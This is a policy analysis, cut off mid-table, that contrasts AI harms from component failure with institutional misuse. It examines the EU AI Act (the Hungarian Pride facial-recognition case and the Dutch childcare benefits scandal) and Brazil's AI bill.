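# AI risk as component failure or institutional misuse: how national strategies and standards bodies classify it

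## Two accounts of how AI causes harm

Governments, standards bodies and researchers classify artificial intelligence (AI) risks to decide what to forbid, what to test and whom to hold responsible. When the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), nearly 20 national AI plans existed. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that researchers there and at MIT had mapped more than 1,000 governance documents by April 2026.

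Two accounts of how AI causes harm recur in this literature. In the first, the danger comes from a system that makes errors, is biased, is vulnerable to attack, or pursues a goal nobody gave it. In the second, an organisation uses a working system against people under its power. Legislators who hold the first view tend to favour accuracy tests and security requirements. Those measures do little for the residents of a city whose police track protesters with software that works. The residents need a prohibition, a warrant requirement, or a court that will hear their complaints.

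### Four sources of harm

In the component-failure framing, harm arises when an AI system fails to do what it should because of error, bias, fragility, insecurity or unintended goals. For example, a bank's fraud filter might mistake a customer's holiday purchase for theft and freeze the card. Neither the bank nor the customer wanted this, and a better filter would prevent it.

Institutional misuse occurs when a government, company or other organisation uses an AI system, often one that works as designed, in a way that wrongs people under the organisation's power. For example, an employer might use software to read staff messages, correctly identify who is organising a union, and then let those people's contracts lapse.

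Outsider misuse is the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists, hostile states or anyone else the rule-maker treats as an adversary. For example, a fraudster might clone a young man's voice and phone his grandmother to ask for money. Who counts as an outsider depends on who writes the rules. A government would class a foreign intelligence service that spies on it as an outsider, even though the service is an institution to citizens of its own country.

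Structural risk arises from incentives, competition or shifts of power around AI, rather than from a single faulty system or wrongdoer. For example, if local newspapers adopt AI writing tools because their rivals have, a town may some years later have no reporter attending council meetings, even though every tool worked and no editor wanted that result. Structural risk overlaps with institutional misuse, since organisations that wrong people are often under competitive pressure too. As a rough guide, a harm is institutional misuse if an identifiable organisation could end it by reversing its own decision.

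### A failed part and an unsafe whole

Safety engineers drew a related distinction well before governments wrote AI strategies. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson of MIT separates reliability from safety. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is "an event involving an unplanned ...". A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe.

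Leveson's example of an accident without a failed part is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as was normal. The software engineers had taken such signals as proof of touchdown, so the program shut down the descent engines and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not worked out how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and more reliable legs or code would not have prevented it.

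Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more generally that software causes losses when "it does exactly what the developers intended it to do" and that behaviour is unsafe in its setting. She distinguishes three levels of cause: events, such as an explosion; the conditions behind them, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who misses a signal; and the systemic factors behind those conditions, such as production pressure, complacency and poor maintenance. She argues that the process industry has concentrated on the first two. She also defines risk by the power of the controls that keep a system within its safety constraints, rather than by the usual combination of the probability and severity of failures.

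Leveson's distinction between requirements and constraints also applies, with little adjustment, to public uses of AI. Requirements come from an organisation's mission, and constraints limit the acceptable ways of pursuing it. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not harming its neighbours is a constraint. For a police force, the mission would be finding wanted people and the constraint would be not watching everyone else. A camera network can fully serve that mission and still violate the constraint. Leveson adds that the surest way to enforce a constraint may be "not to build or operate the system at all", which is also the reasoning behind an outright ban.

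The safety-engineering account does not cover institutional misuse, because Leveson defines an accident as unplanned, and the employer who goes looking for union organisers has planned the loss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tradition to AI and advises analysts to assume, in general, that the people who run a system are acting in good faith to avoid failure. That is a sensible rule for investigating a reactor accident but a poor one for investigating a ministry that wants the surveillance.

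### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accidents, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's summary, are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. Misuse means that people use AI unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these categories left out a great deal and added a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. They illustrate it with railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

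A more careful engineer could make an accident much less likely, and stopping a criminal could do the same for misuse, but changing one agent's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. Later writers have taken the idea of structural risk much further, to a gradual loss of human influence over institutions.

In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman, and her death has been described as a software fault, an operator's crime and a product of commercial pressure. Each description implies that a different person should have acted. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they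 felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Kroll and colleagues describe the same crash as a failure to recognise a cyclist, and dwell on the safety driver, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse would cover a ministry as well as a gang, but their examples almost all involve outsiders: faked video for political disruption, automated phishing, and drones turned into bombs. The remedy they associate with misuse is to change "the motivations, incentives or access of a malicious individual". They place privacy erosion under structure, as a result of cheaper data collection, though they briefly acknowledge that it could also be malicious. An agency that has lawful access to a system and intends what it does with it falls somewhere between the categories.

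Later classifications still have no settled place for institutional misuse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sorts harms into intentional ones, where the builder or user means to do harm; unintentional ones; and "inappropriate deployments" of systems that are immature or that people misunderstand. A welfare office that uses a mature, well-understood system to shorten its list of claimants, and whose staff believe they are doing their jobs, fits awkwardly into all three. A 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), uses misuse, accident, systemic risk and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

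*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of existing classifications, gives a rough count of how the field assigns causes. It extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and could code 1,480 of them by cause. It attributed 42% to a decision or action of an AI system, 38% to humans, and 21% to an interaction between the two or to no clear source (the shares are rounded). Intentional and unintentional causes accounted for 35% each. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it.

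Humans appear in these figures almost as often as AI systems, so the figures do not support the complaint that experts see only faulty machines. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts all human decisions and actions in a single class, "human", with no separate entry for institutions. A police force that uses AI to search crowds for dissidents and a terrorist who attacks a crowd with an AI-guided drone would both count as human, intentional and post-deployment. The repository's other classification, by type of harm, puts malicious surveillance under "Malicious Actors", next to fraud and cyberattacks.

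Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes into human and AI is a simplification. Their percentages count entries in frameworks and don't measure how likely or severe the harms are. They also warn that the same word can refer to different risks. "Privacy" may mean protection from a model that leaks its training data or from government surveillance, and a safeguard against the leak does not prevent the surveillance.

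### The error-free test

A harm passes the error-free test if it would remain even if the system made no mistakes. This test separates component failure from the other three sources. Better engineering alone cannot remove a harm that passes.

Suppose that cameras in a city's stations scan 1,000,000 people, that 100 of them are on a wanted list, and that the software detects 90 of those 100. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the other 999,900 people set off about 1,000 false alerts. Roughly eleven in twelve alerts then flag the wrong person, even though the software correctly clears 99.9% of the people who are not wanted, because those people outnumber the wanted by almost ten thousand to one. If engineers reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.001%, the false alerts fall to about 10 and nine in ten alerts are correct.

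| Invented case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% | 1,000,000 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | about 90% | 1,000,000 |
| No errors of any kind | 100 | 0 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The improvement is worth having because about 990 people no longer risk a police stop for resembling someone else. The last column does not change, since a million people still go through an identity check, nearly all of them without being suspected of anything. If the wanted list instead named 100 people who attended a demonstration, the perfect system would be the most harmful of the three, because it would find all 100. Police forces, including Brazil's, already use live facial recognition, so the example is plausible.

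A use that passes the test is not necessarily wrong. A city might decide, after a public argument and a vote, that finding 100 violent offenders justifies scanning a million travellers. Engineers cannot settle that question by making the system more accurate. The test also does not distinguish institutional misuse from misuse by outsiders, since the cloned voice on the grandmother's telephone passes it too. Distinguishing them requires looking at who acted. Whoever writes the specification also has a large say in what later counts as a "mistake". Leveson points out that failure is always relative to requirements, and that no behaviour counts as a failure where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement.

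This difficulty is greatest with bias, which can be a defect and a policy choice at once. Kroll and colleagues cite a well-known American model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using past healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. One can call the proxy a defect and look for a better one, but such a model might predict costs very well. Somebody decided to use spending as the measure of need, and an organisation concerned mainly with its budget could defend that decision as sound.

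In policing, fixing the model may not remove the harm. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) considers crime-prediction software that engineers have adjusted to meet a fairness metric. Officers still use their discretion, and in a biased force they still make more arrests in already over-policed neighbourhoods. Those arrests then become training data for the next version.

Dobbe's two Dutch cases show how errors and policy mix. SyRI was a government system that used statistical profiles to direct fraud investigations. In 2020 the Hague District Court held the system and its legislation unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights. In the passage Dobbe quotes, the court objected that the legislation gave no information about which facts could justify treating a person as a higher risk, and greater accuracy would not have met that objection. In the childcare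 benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many had to sell their homes or cars. An error-free system would not have made these false accusations, but it could still have selected families by ethnicity and income and given them no proper way to contest a verdict.

### The case for a sociotechnical approach

If harm depends on how an organisation uses a system, a regulator who examines only the system will miss much of the harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University extends this criticism to AI risk management as a whole. It argues that each developer or deployer now reduces the hazards in its own component, but nobody checks whether these reductions together mean that fewer people are harmed. The essay recommends a sociotechnical approach, which treats software, staff, procedures and the surrounding institutions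 as one system.

The essay uses Hurricane Katrina as a comparison. Attention to the broken levee led to a flood-control system that cost $14.5 billion. But depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and a new levee does not fix those problems. The essay recommends that policymakers start with the harm, identify the technical and organisational factors that produce it, and only then choose where to intervene. It also recommends holding deployers accountable for particular uses and bringing in outside experts, so that companies do not assess their own work.

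Its worked example is sexual images that people create or share without consent. Dataset makers can filter these images out, model developers can test for them, payment firms can refuse to serve sites that sell them, and platforms can take them down when a victim reports them. Victims' organisations are better placed than engineers to judge what counts as abuse.

Some scholars the essay cites would still leave most of the work to companies, arguing that regulators lack the expertise and money. The essay accepts that company expertise is necessary but denies that it is enough, because firms lack independence. That answer is persuasive for the images, partly because everyone involved agrees that they are harmful. A security ministry that wants to know who attended a demonstration is a harder case. If the ministry assesses its own use of AI, it may count identifying the demonstrators as a success,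 and an outside expert who disagrees will change nothing without the power to stop that use.

### Five questions for a policy document

That power depends on the kind of document. A strategy states what a government intends to do. It can guide ministries and budgets but seldom gives citizens rights they can enforce. A law binds the people and bodies it covers, usually with a regulator and penalties to enforce it, though a security exemption may wholly or partly exclude defence, national security or policing. A voluntary standard describes good practice, and organisations can choose whether to follow it unless a statute, contract or purchasing rule makes it compulsory. A strategy can therefore condemn a harm strongly and still leave it ungoverned, meaning without a binding duty, a responsible body or a remedy.

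The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) examines legislation by the harm, the factors that should shape the intervention, and the actor the law targets. Institutional misuse calls for closer attention to the state and the person affected.

1. Where does the harm come from, according to the document? Real documents mix the framings, and a law may require accuracy tests in one article and forbid a use outright in another. It helps to see which framing has the binding duties attached.

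2. Does the harm pass the error-free test? If it does, and the document offers only testing, the remedy does not match the problem.

3. Who carries the duty? The developer builds a system or model, and the deployer uses it on or for other people. A developer's duty to test a camera's accuracy leaves the police free to choose whose faces go on the list.

4. Can the state be the wrongdoer? A government may appear in its own documents as regulator, investor and victim of foreign attack without ever appearing as a possible source of harm. Or the rules may cover it in general and exempt the agencies with the most power over people.

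5. What remedy does an affected person have? It might be an explanation, a correction, compensation or a court order that stops the use. All of these depend on the person finding out, and someone who walked past a camera that raised no alert will usually never know that it scanned her.

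## The European Union: product-safety rules and a list of banned uses

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers both component failure and institutional misuse. It builds on EU product-safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy must show that the product meets set requirements before selling it. Legislators added a list of banned uses of AI and a list of uses that are legal only under extra duties. The product rules deal mainly with defects, while the lists and a few duties on deployers deal with what organisations do to people with AI.

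### Tiers and technical duties

*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes four risk tiers in the EU AI Act. The Act bans the top tier, which includes social scoring. Most of the duties apply to the second tier, high-risk systems such as those used for hiring or credit. Chatbots fall in the third tier, where the main duty is to tell users they are dealing with a machine. Few or no duties apply to the bottom tier, which includes spam filters. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

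A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services including welfare, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must then meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. The developer sets up a risk management system, checks the training and test data for quality and bias, writes technical documentation, builds in logging, gives the deployer instructions, and designs the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The last step is the conformity assessment, a check that the system meets all these requirements.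 Developers can rely on European harmonised standards for this check, and most developers of Annex III systems carry it out themselves. Among these systems, outside assessors have a role only for biometric ones, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to covering misuse by the customer. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), a study of the draft law, describes it as a backup that requires developers to find and reduce the risks that remain after they meet the specific requirements. The final text covers risks to fundamental rights and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but Article 9(3) restricts the whole duty to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For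 example, the Act does not require the developer of a face-matching system to try to control whom the police put on a watchlist, because the developer could limit the list's size but not choose the names.

According to the 2026 amendment, the high-risk requirements address "specific risks inherent to AI systems", such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. This closely matches the component-failure framing. Irigoyen and colleagues similarly define high-risk systems as those whose "malfunction" could affect safety or rights, but Annex III classifies systems by their purpose. A system for assessing asylum claims is therefore high-risk however accurate it is, although most of the duties that then apply treat it as a product that might fail.

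### Bans and duties for deployers

Article 5 instead bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, software that infers emotions at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the use of biometric data to infer someone's sexual orientation, political opinions or trade union membership. Several of these harms can occur even when the software makes no errors. For example, an employer that uses software to infer its workers' emotions breaks the law even if the inferences are correct.

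In 2026 legislators added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. Regulators can therefore act separately against a careless developer and a malicious user, which the Act allows for few other harms.

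For high-risk systems, the main duty aimed at institutions is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must complete one before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those groups, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

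A police force that answered those questions honestly would have to write down that its accurate cameras might deter people from demonstrating, but it could still use them. The force must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval, and the Act does not require the force to consult the people affected. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of their data-protection assessments and requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire template. This saves work but also makes it easier to treat the assessment as a form to fill in.

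### Exclusions, exceptions and self-assessment

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, including private contractors working for an intelligence service. If a police force later uses the same system in ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. Whether the Act applies therefore depends largely on how a government labels its purpose, and a government that regards a protest movement as a security threat has a reason to cite national security to avoid the Act's duties.

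The Act covers policing, with exceptions. The best-known ban in Article 5 is on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which means using cameras to pick individuals out of a crowd at a distance, usually by their faces. A member state can pass a law allowing it for certain purposes. Unlike most of the other bans, this one covers only use, so a European company may still build and sell such systems. The ban does not apply when police run the same kind of identification on recorded footage, which falls under the looser rules of Article 26(10).

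| | Live identification | Identification after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Banned, with exceptions | Permitted as a high-risk use |
| Permitted police purposes | Finding missing people and certain victims; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any use with a link to a criminal offence, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of an offence, or a missing person |
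| Approval by a judge or another authority | Before use; in an emergency, police must request it within 24 hours | Before use or within 48 hours, but not needed for the first identification of a potential suspect |
| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The after-the-event rules depend heavily on what national law counts as an offence. If a government makes it a crime to attend a march, its police can link everyone in the crowd to an offence. Each marcher is then arguably a potential suspect whom police are identifying for the first time, so the search doesn't need a judge's approval. The live rules protect better against this, because the crime must be on an EU list and carry a long maximum sentence.

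Another gap is that developers can decide for themselves whether some systems are high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a developer may conclude that a system with a purpose listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The developer must document that conclusion and register the system. In 2026 the European Union kept both duties but shortened the registration form. Authorities can ask for the assessment and overrule it, but they first have to notice the case.

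Whether a system is high-risk is often open to disagreement. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites an appliedAI Institute study of more than 100 AI systems, which rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk and could not classify the other 40%. The study predates the Act's final wording, so it measures the difficulty of classification rather than any abuse of Article 6(3). Under that article, a system that profiles individuals is always high-risk if its purpose is in Annex III. Many of the systems that institutions could use to wrong people profile individuals, so the gap left by Article 6(3) is probably narrower than it first looks.

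### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in an amending regulation, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The National Law Review reported that it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

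| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the bans; duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, apart from the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

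The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. A missing standard is a real difficulty for a developer who has to prove "appropriate" accuracy. But the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26's limits on after-the-event identification and Article 27's rights impact assessment. A police force should be able to assess whom its cameras might harm without a harmonised standard.

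The amendment also clarifies a grace period. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy an unassessed hiring tool in 2029. The 2024 text sets a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

### Facial recognition at Hungary's banned Pride marches

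Hungary tested the Act's best-known ban within weeks of it taking effect. On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate, according to *Legal analysis*, a paper by the European digital-rights network EDRi. One amendment prohibited assemblies that broke an existing ban on "depicting or promoting homosexuality" to children, and made attending them an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine. Another allowed the authorities to use facial recognition for all infractions, including jaywalking. Previously they could use it only for those that carried a jail sentence.

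The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the system, which holds biometric templates (numerical descriptions of faces) made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences. In the standard procedure, the police send a picture and two of the institute's experts must independently agree on a match. In infraction cases, the police can use a faster route and connect directly to the system, which compares a still image with the register and returns the codes of the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of them may be the suspect.

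Whether this breaks the ban depends first on the meaning of "real-time". The Act's definition covers identification "without a significant delay" and includes short delays to prevent evasion. Commission guidelines add that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. EDRi argues that Hungarian police can start an infraction procedure on the spot, so an officer could film a marcher and receive five possible names while the march is still going on. On that reading, the use is real-time even though the software works on still images.

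It is also plausible that the police searches count as after-the-event identification. A recital of the Act puts searches of footage recorded before the system is used in that category, and if officers film on Saturday and search on Monday, the people they filmed have already left. EDRi replies that the Hungarian statute does not require the police to wait. This seems to be the weaker part of its case, because Article 5 bans a use, and a statute that permits both fast and slow searches is not itself a use. EDRi was also reasoning from the text of the laws. It had filed a freedom of information request to find out what the police do in practice, and it asked the AI Office to make its own enquiries.

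A second dispute concerns "law enforcement", which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences. If attending a banned march is only an infraction, Hungary could argue that the Act's ban on live facial recognition does not apply. EDRi answers that European courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its classification in national law, and that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison. It also argues that the alternative would be absurd, because people suspected of trivial offences would have less protection against facial recognition than those suspected of crimes. That argument is persuasive, and none of the exceptions to the ban on live use covers a peaceful march.

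The Commission did not settle either question in public. Its spokesperson told Euronews (2025) in March that the answer would depend on whether police used the software live or afterwards. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that the Commission would examine the plans. In September, ahead of another Pride march in the city of Pécs, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and two other groups were still urging the Commission to open infringement proceedings (ECNL, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*, 2025).

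In 2025, the AI Act treated police identifying a marcher within ten minutes differently from police identifying her two days later, though the delay makes little difference to someone who is fined. If the police searched their recordings afterwards, the Act placed no restriction on them, because its high-risk duties were not yet in force, and they still are not.

The June 2025 march went ahead despite the ban, with 350,000 to 400,000 people by the organisers' estimate, according to Czene's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026). A court ruling and an election then changed the situation. Ellerton's *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that the underlying child-protection law broke EU law. Viktor Orbán's party lost the parliamentary election the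 same month, and a new government took office in May. By June the authorities had dropped charges over the Pride marches, including those against the mayor of Budapest, according to Mandiner's *Karácsony Gergely fellélegezhet, az NGO-k ünnepelnek* (2026).

Police did not ban the 2026 march, although the law that allowed them to was still in force. A lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Czene that he suspected the change of government was the reason. Police banned the march one year and not the next, with the same software and statutes in place, as one would expect of institutional misuse. In October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child-protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). That takes away the ground on which police banned the marches. The reported changes do not include the 2025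 rule that allowed facial recognition for every infraction, and a future government could use it against another kind of protest.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch authorities falsely accused parents of fraud before the Act existed, so any effect of the Act on the case is hypothetical. The tax administration, which paid childcare benefits, used a risk model to score applications, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications. When they found fraud, or just missing paperwork, they often demanded a whole year's benefit back, which for some parents meant tens of thousands of euros.

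Such a model would now count as high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The developer could not use the exemption in Article 6(3), since the model profiled individuals. The tax administration would have had to examine its data for bias under Article 10, test accuracy under Article 15 and arrange human oversight under Article 14. It would also have had to tell parents that it was using the system under Article 26 and assess the effect on their rights under Article 27. Nationality would have appeared in the technical documentation, where an inspector could have seen it.

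The ban on social scoring might also have applied. It covers scores based on personal characteristics that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat some scoring for welfare fraud as forbidden if it relies on traits unrelated to fraud. But the administration would have argued that it was checking benefit claims with data relevant to benefits. Because it was both developer and deployer, it would have assessed its own product and then its own use of it.

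Several harms would have remained. Officials demanded full repayment because of how they interpreted benefits law, and even with a perfect model, parents who really had lost a receipt would have received equally harsh letters. The Act has no rule on how severely an agency may treat people a system selects. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, but the administration could have replied that its model only chose the file and an official made the decision. The Act also doesn't provide compensation. A family could complain to the market surveillance authority, but each member state decides how far regulators can fine public bodies.

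The 2026 amendment allows agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in their systems. The European Union attached strict safeguards and stated that this provision does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

### Courts, data protection and the Charter

Defenders of the Act can fairly answer that legislators never meant it to address these harms alone. Article 2(7) leaves EU data-protection law intact, and that law applies to both cases. The Law Enforcement Directive, which sets the EU's data-protection rules for policing, allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, told Euronews that facial recognition at the march would clearly breach data-protection law whatever the AI Act said. The EU's Charter of Fundamental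 Rights protects privacy, assembly and equality, and allows only necessary and proportionate limits on those rights. These tests consider the purpose of a use as well as its accuracy, so they can cover harms that pass the error-free test.

There is good evidence for this defence. The Hague court stopped SyRI, the Dutch fraud-profiling system, on human rights grounds without any AI statute. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful solo protester. Police had traced the protester with facial recognition and a court had imposed a fine for a minor offence, facts similar to Hungary's. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data. The EU's Court of Justice applied law other than the AI Act when it found against the Hungarian child-protection law.

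The weakness is mostly timing. Hungary passed its child-protection law in June 2021, and the judgment came almost five years later, after the police had banned a march. Dutch families did go to court, but until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the rule that they must repay everything. One part of the Dutch state paid the fine for the nationality data to another. Court cases also depend on someone knowing that a system has singled her out and being able to afford a lawyer. Impact assessments and prior approval by a judge are supposed to make up for this by preventing harm, but the EU has postponed both for after-the-event identification until the end of 2027.

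The defence is least convincing for national security. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and national security remains their own responsibility. Governments cannot escape EU law altogether by invoking national security. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy rules still apply when a state orders telephone companies to keep or hand over customers' data. But when an intelligence service runs its own cameras and matching software without a company's help, the AI Act does not apply, and EU data-protection law mostly does not either. A person the service identifies, rightly or wrongly, has to rely on her national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, and she must first find out that she was identified.

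## Brazil: a ban on live facial recognition with exceptions for the police

Brazil has no general AI law. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the main proposal, Bill 2338/2023, in May 2023, using a draft by a commission of jurists. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. The bill borrows its tiers of banned and high-risk uses from the EU's AI Act. It is more explicit than the Act that the state itself may cause the harm, but its ban on live facial recognition has exceptions wide enough to cover most of what Brazilian police already do with the technology.

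### Rights, bans and duties for public bodies

Article 5 gives anyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, to have their data protected, and to have unlawful discrimination corrected. For high-risk systems, Article 6 adds the right to receive an explanation, challenge the result, and have a human review it. Explanations must be free and in plain language, though companies can withhold trade secrets. Article 11 lets people defend these rights before the regulator or in court, individually or collectively. Collective claims could help against surveillance, because an association might sue over a camera network without first finding someone who can prove that it scanned them.

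Article 13 bans uses of "excessive risk". Some of the bans apply to everyone, including those on systems meant to manipulate people into harming themselves or to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban on social scoring applies only to public authorities. They may not use universal scoring of people's social behaviour or personality to decide who gets goods, services or public programmes "in an illegitimate or disproportionate manner". This ban covers accurate scores as well as faulty ones, so it addresses institutional misuse. However, a ministry could still argue that its own scoring is legitimate and proportionate.

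Two other bans cover less than they seem to. Article 13 forbids autonomous weapons, but Article 1 excludes any system built and used only for national defence. The ban would therefore not apply to the army's own weapons and would mainly affect police forces and private firms. Article 13 also forbids using people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing crimes. Article 14, however, lists predicting offences through profiling as a high-risk use, which is legal but subject to extra duties. A police force that already owns such software would presumably rely on Article 14.

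The bill's defence exclusion is narrower than the EU's, which also covers national security. On its face, the bill would apply to an intelligence agency that watched Brazilians for reasons other than defence.

The high-risk list in Article 14 includes hiring and dismissal, school admissions, welfare, emergency calls, medical diagnosis, courts, border control and police analysis of large datasets. Articles 22 and 23 then put extra duties on public bodies. Article 22 mostly concerns access to data and common formats. Article 23 matters more to a person under surveillance:

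- A public body must log who used a high-risk system, in what situation and for what purpose.
- It must offer people a human explanation and review of decisions that significantly affect them, and publish its preliminary risk assessments.
- It must carry out an impact assessment before it uses biometrics to identify people.
- If it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment identifies, it must stop using the system.

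The EU's rights impact assessment has no equivalent of the last duty. But the bill does not say who decides whether the remaining risk is too high, so the police may end up deciding this for their own cameras.

It is also unclear who would supervise the police. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate the system, and sectoral regulators would oversee their own fields. Where no such regulator exists, Article 47 gives the ANPD full powers over "economic activities", which may not include policing. The ANPD could probably still order audits, because Article 49 allows them for systems that produce relevant legal effects, and an arrest has such effects.

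The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which has members from government, business, academia and civil society, supports the bill but objects to Article 12. Under that article, developers and deployers "may" assess a system's level of risk before use. CGI.br calls this contradictory because the whole law depends on knowing which risk tier a system belongs to. It wants to make the assessment compulsory, with a simpler version for small companies. It also wants to ban systems that make sexual images of adults without their consent, since Article 13 covers only images of children.

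Before the final vote, senators took social-media algorithms off the high-risk list at the opposition's request. Article 77 now requires a separate law for content moderation. CGI.br wants Congress to delete that article because it would stop the AI regulator from acting on systems that affect freedom of expression. Senators also dropped a section of worker protections that employers' groups had opposed, though hiring, performance assessment and dismissal remain high-risk uses. Both cuts weakened the bill's protection against institutional misuse by platforms and employers.

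### Four exceptions to the ban

Article 13, IV bans remote biometric identification in real time in places open to the public, except in four situations.

| Permitted purpose | Role of a judge | Limit on seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Gathering evidence in a criminal inquiry or trial | Must authorise the use beforehand, with reasons | Excludes minor offences; requires reasonable evidence against a suspect and no other way to get the proof |
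| (b) Finding crime victims or missing people, or responding to a threat to life or physical safety | None stated | The threat must be serious and imminent |
| (c) Catching people in the act of committing a crime | Police must inform a judge immediately | The crime must carry a sentence of more than two years |
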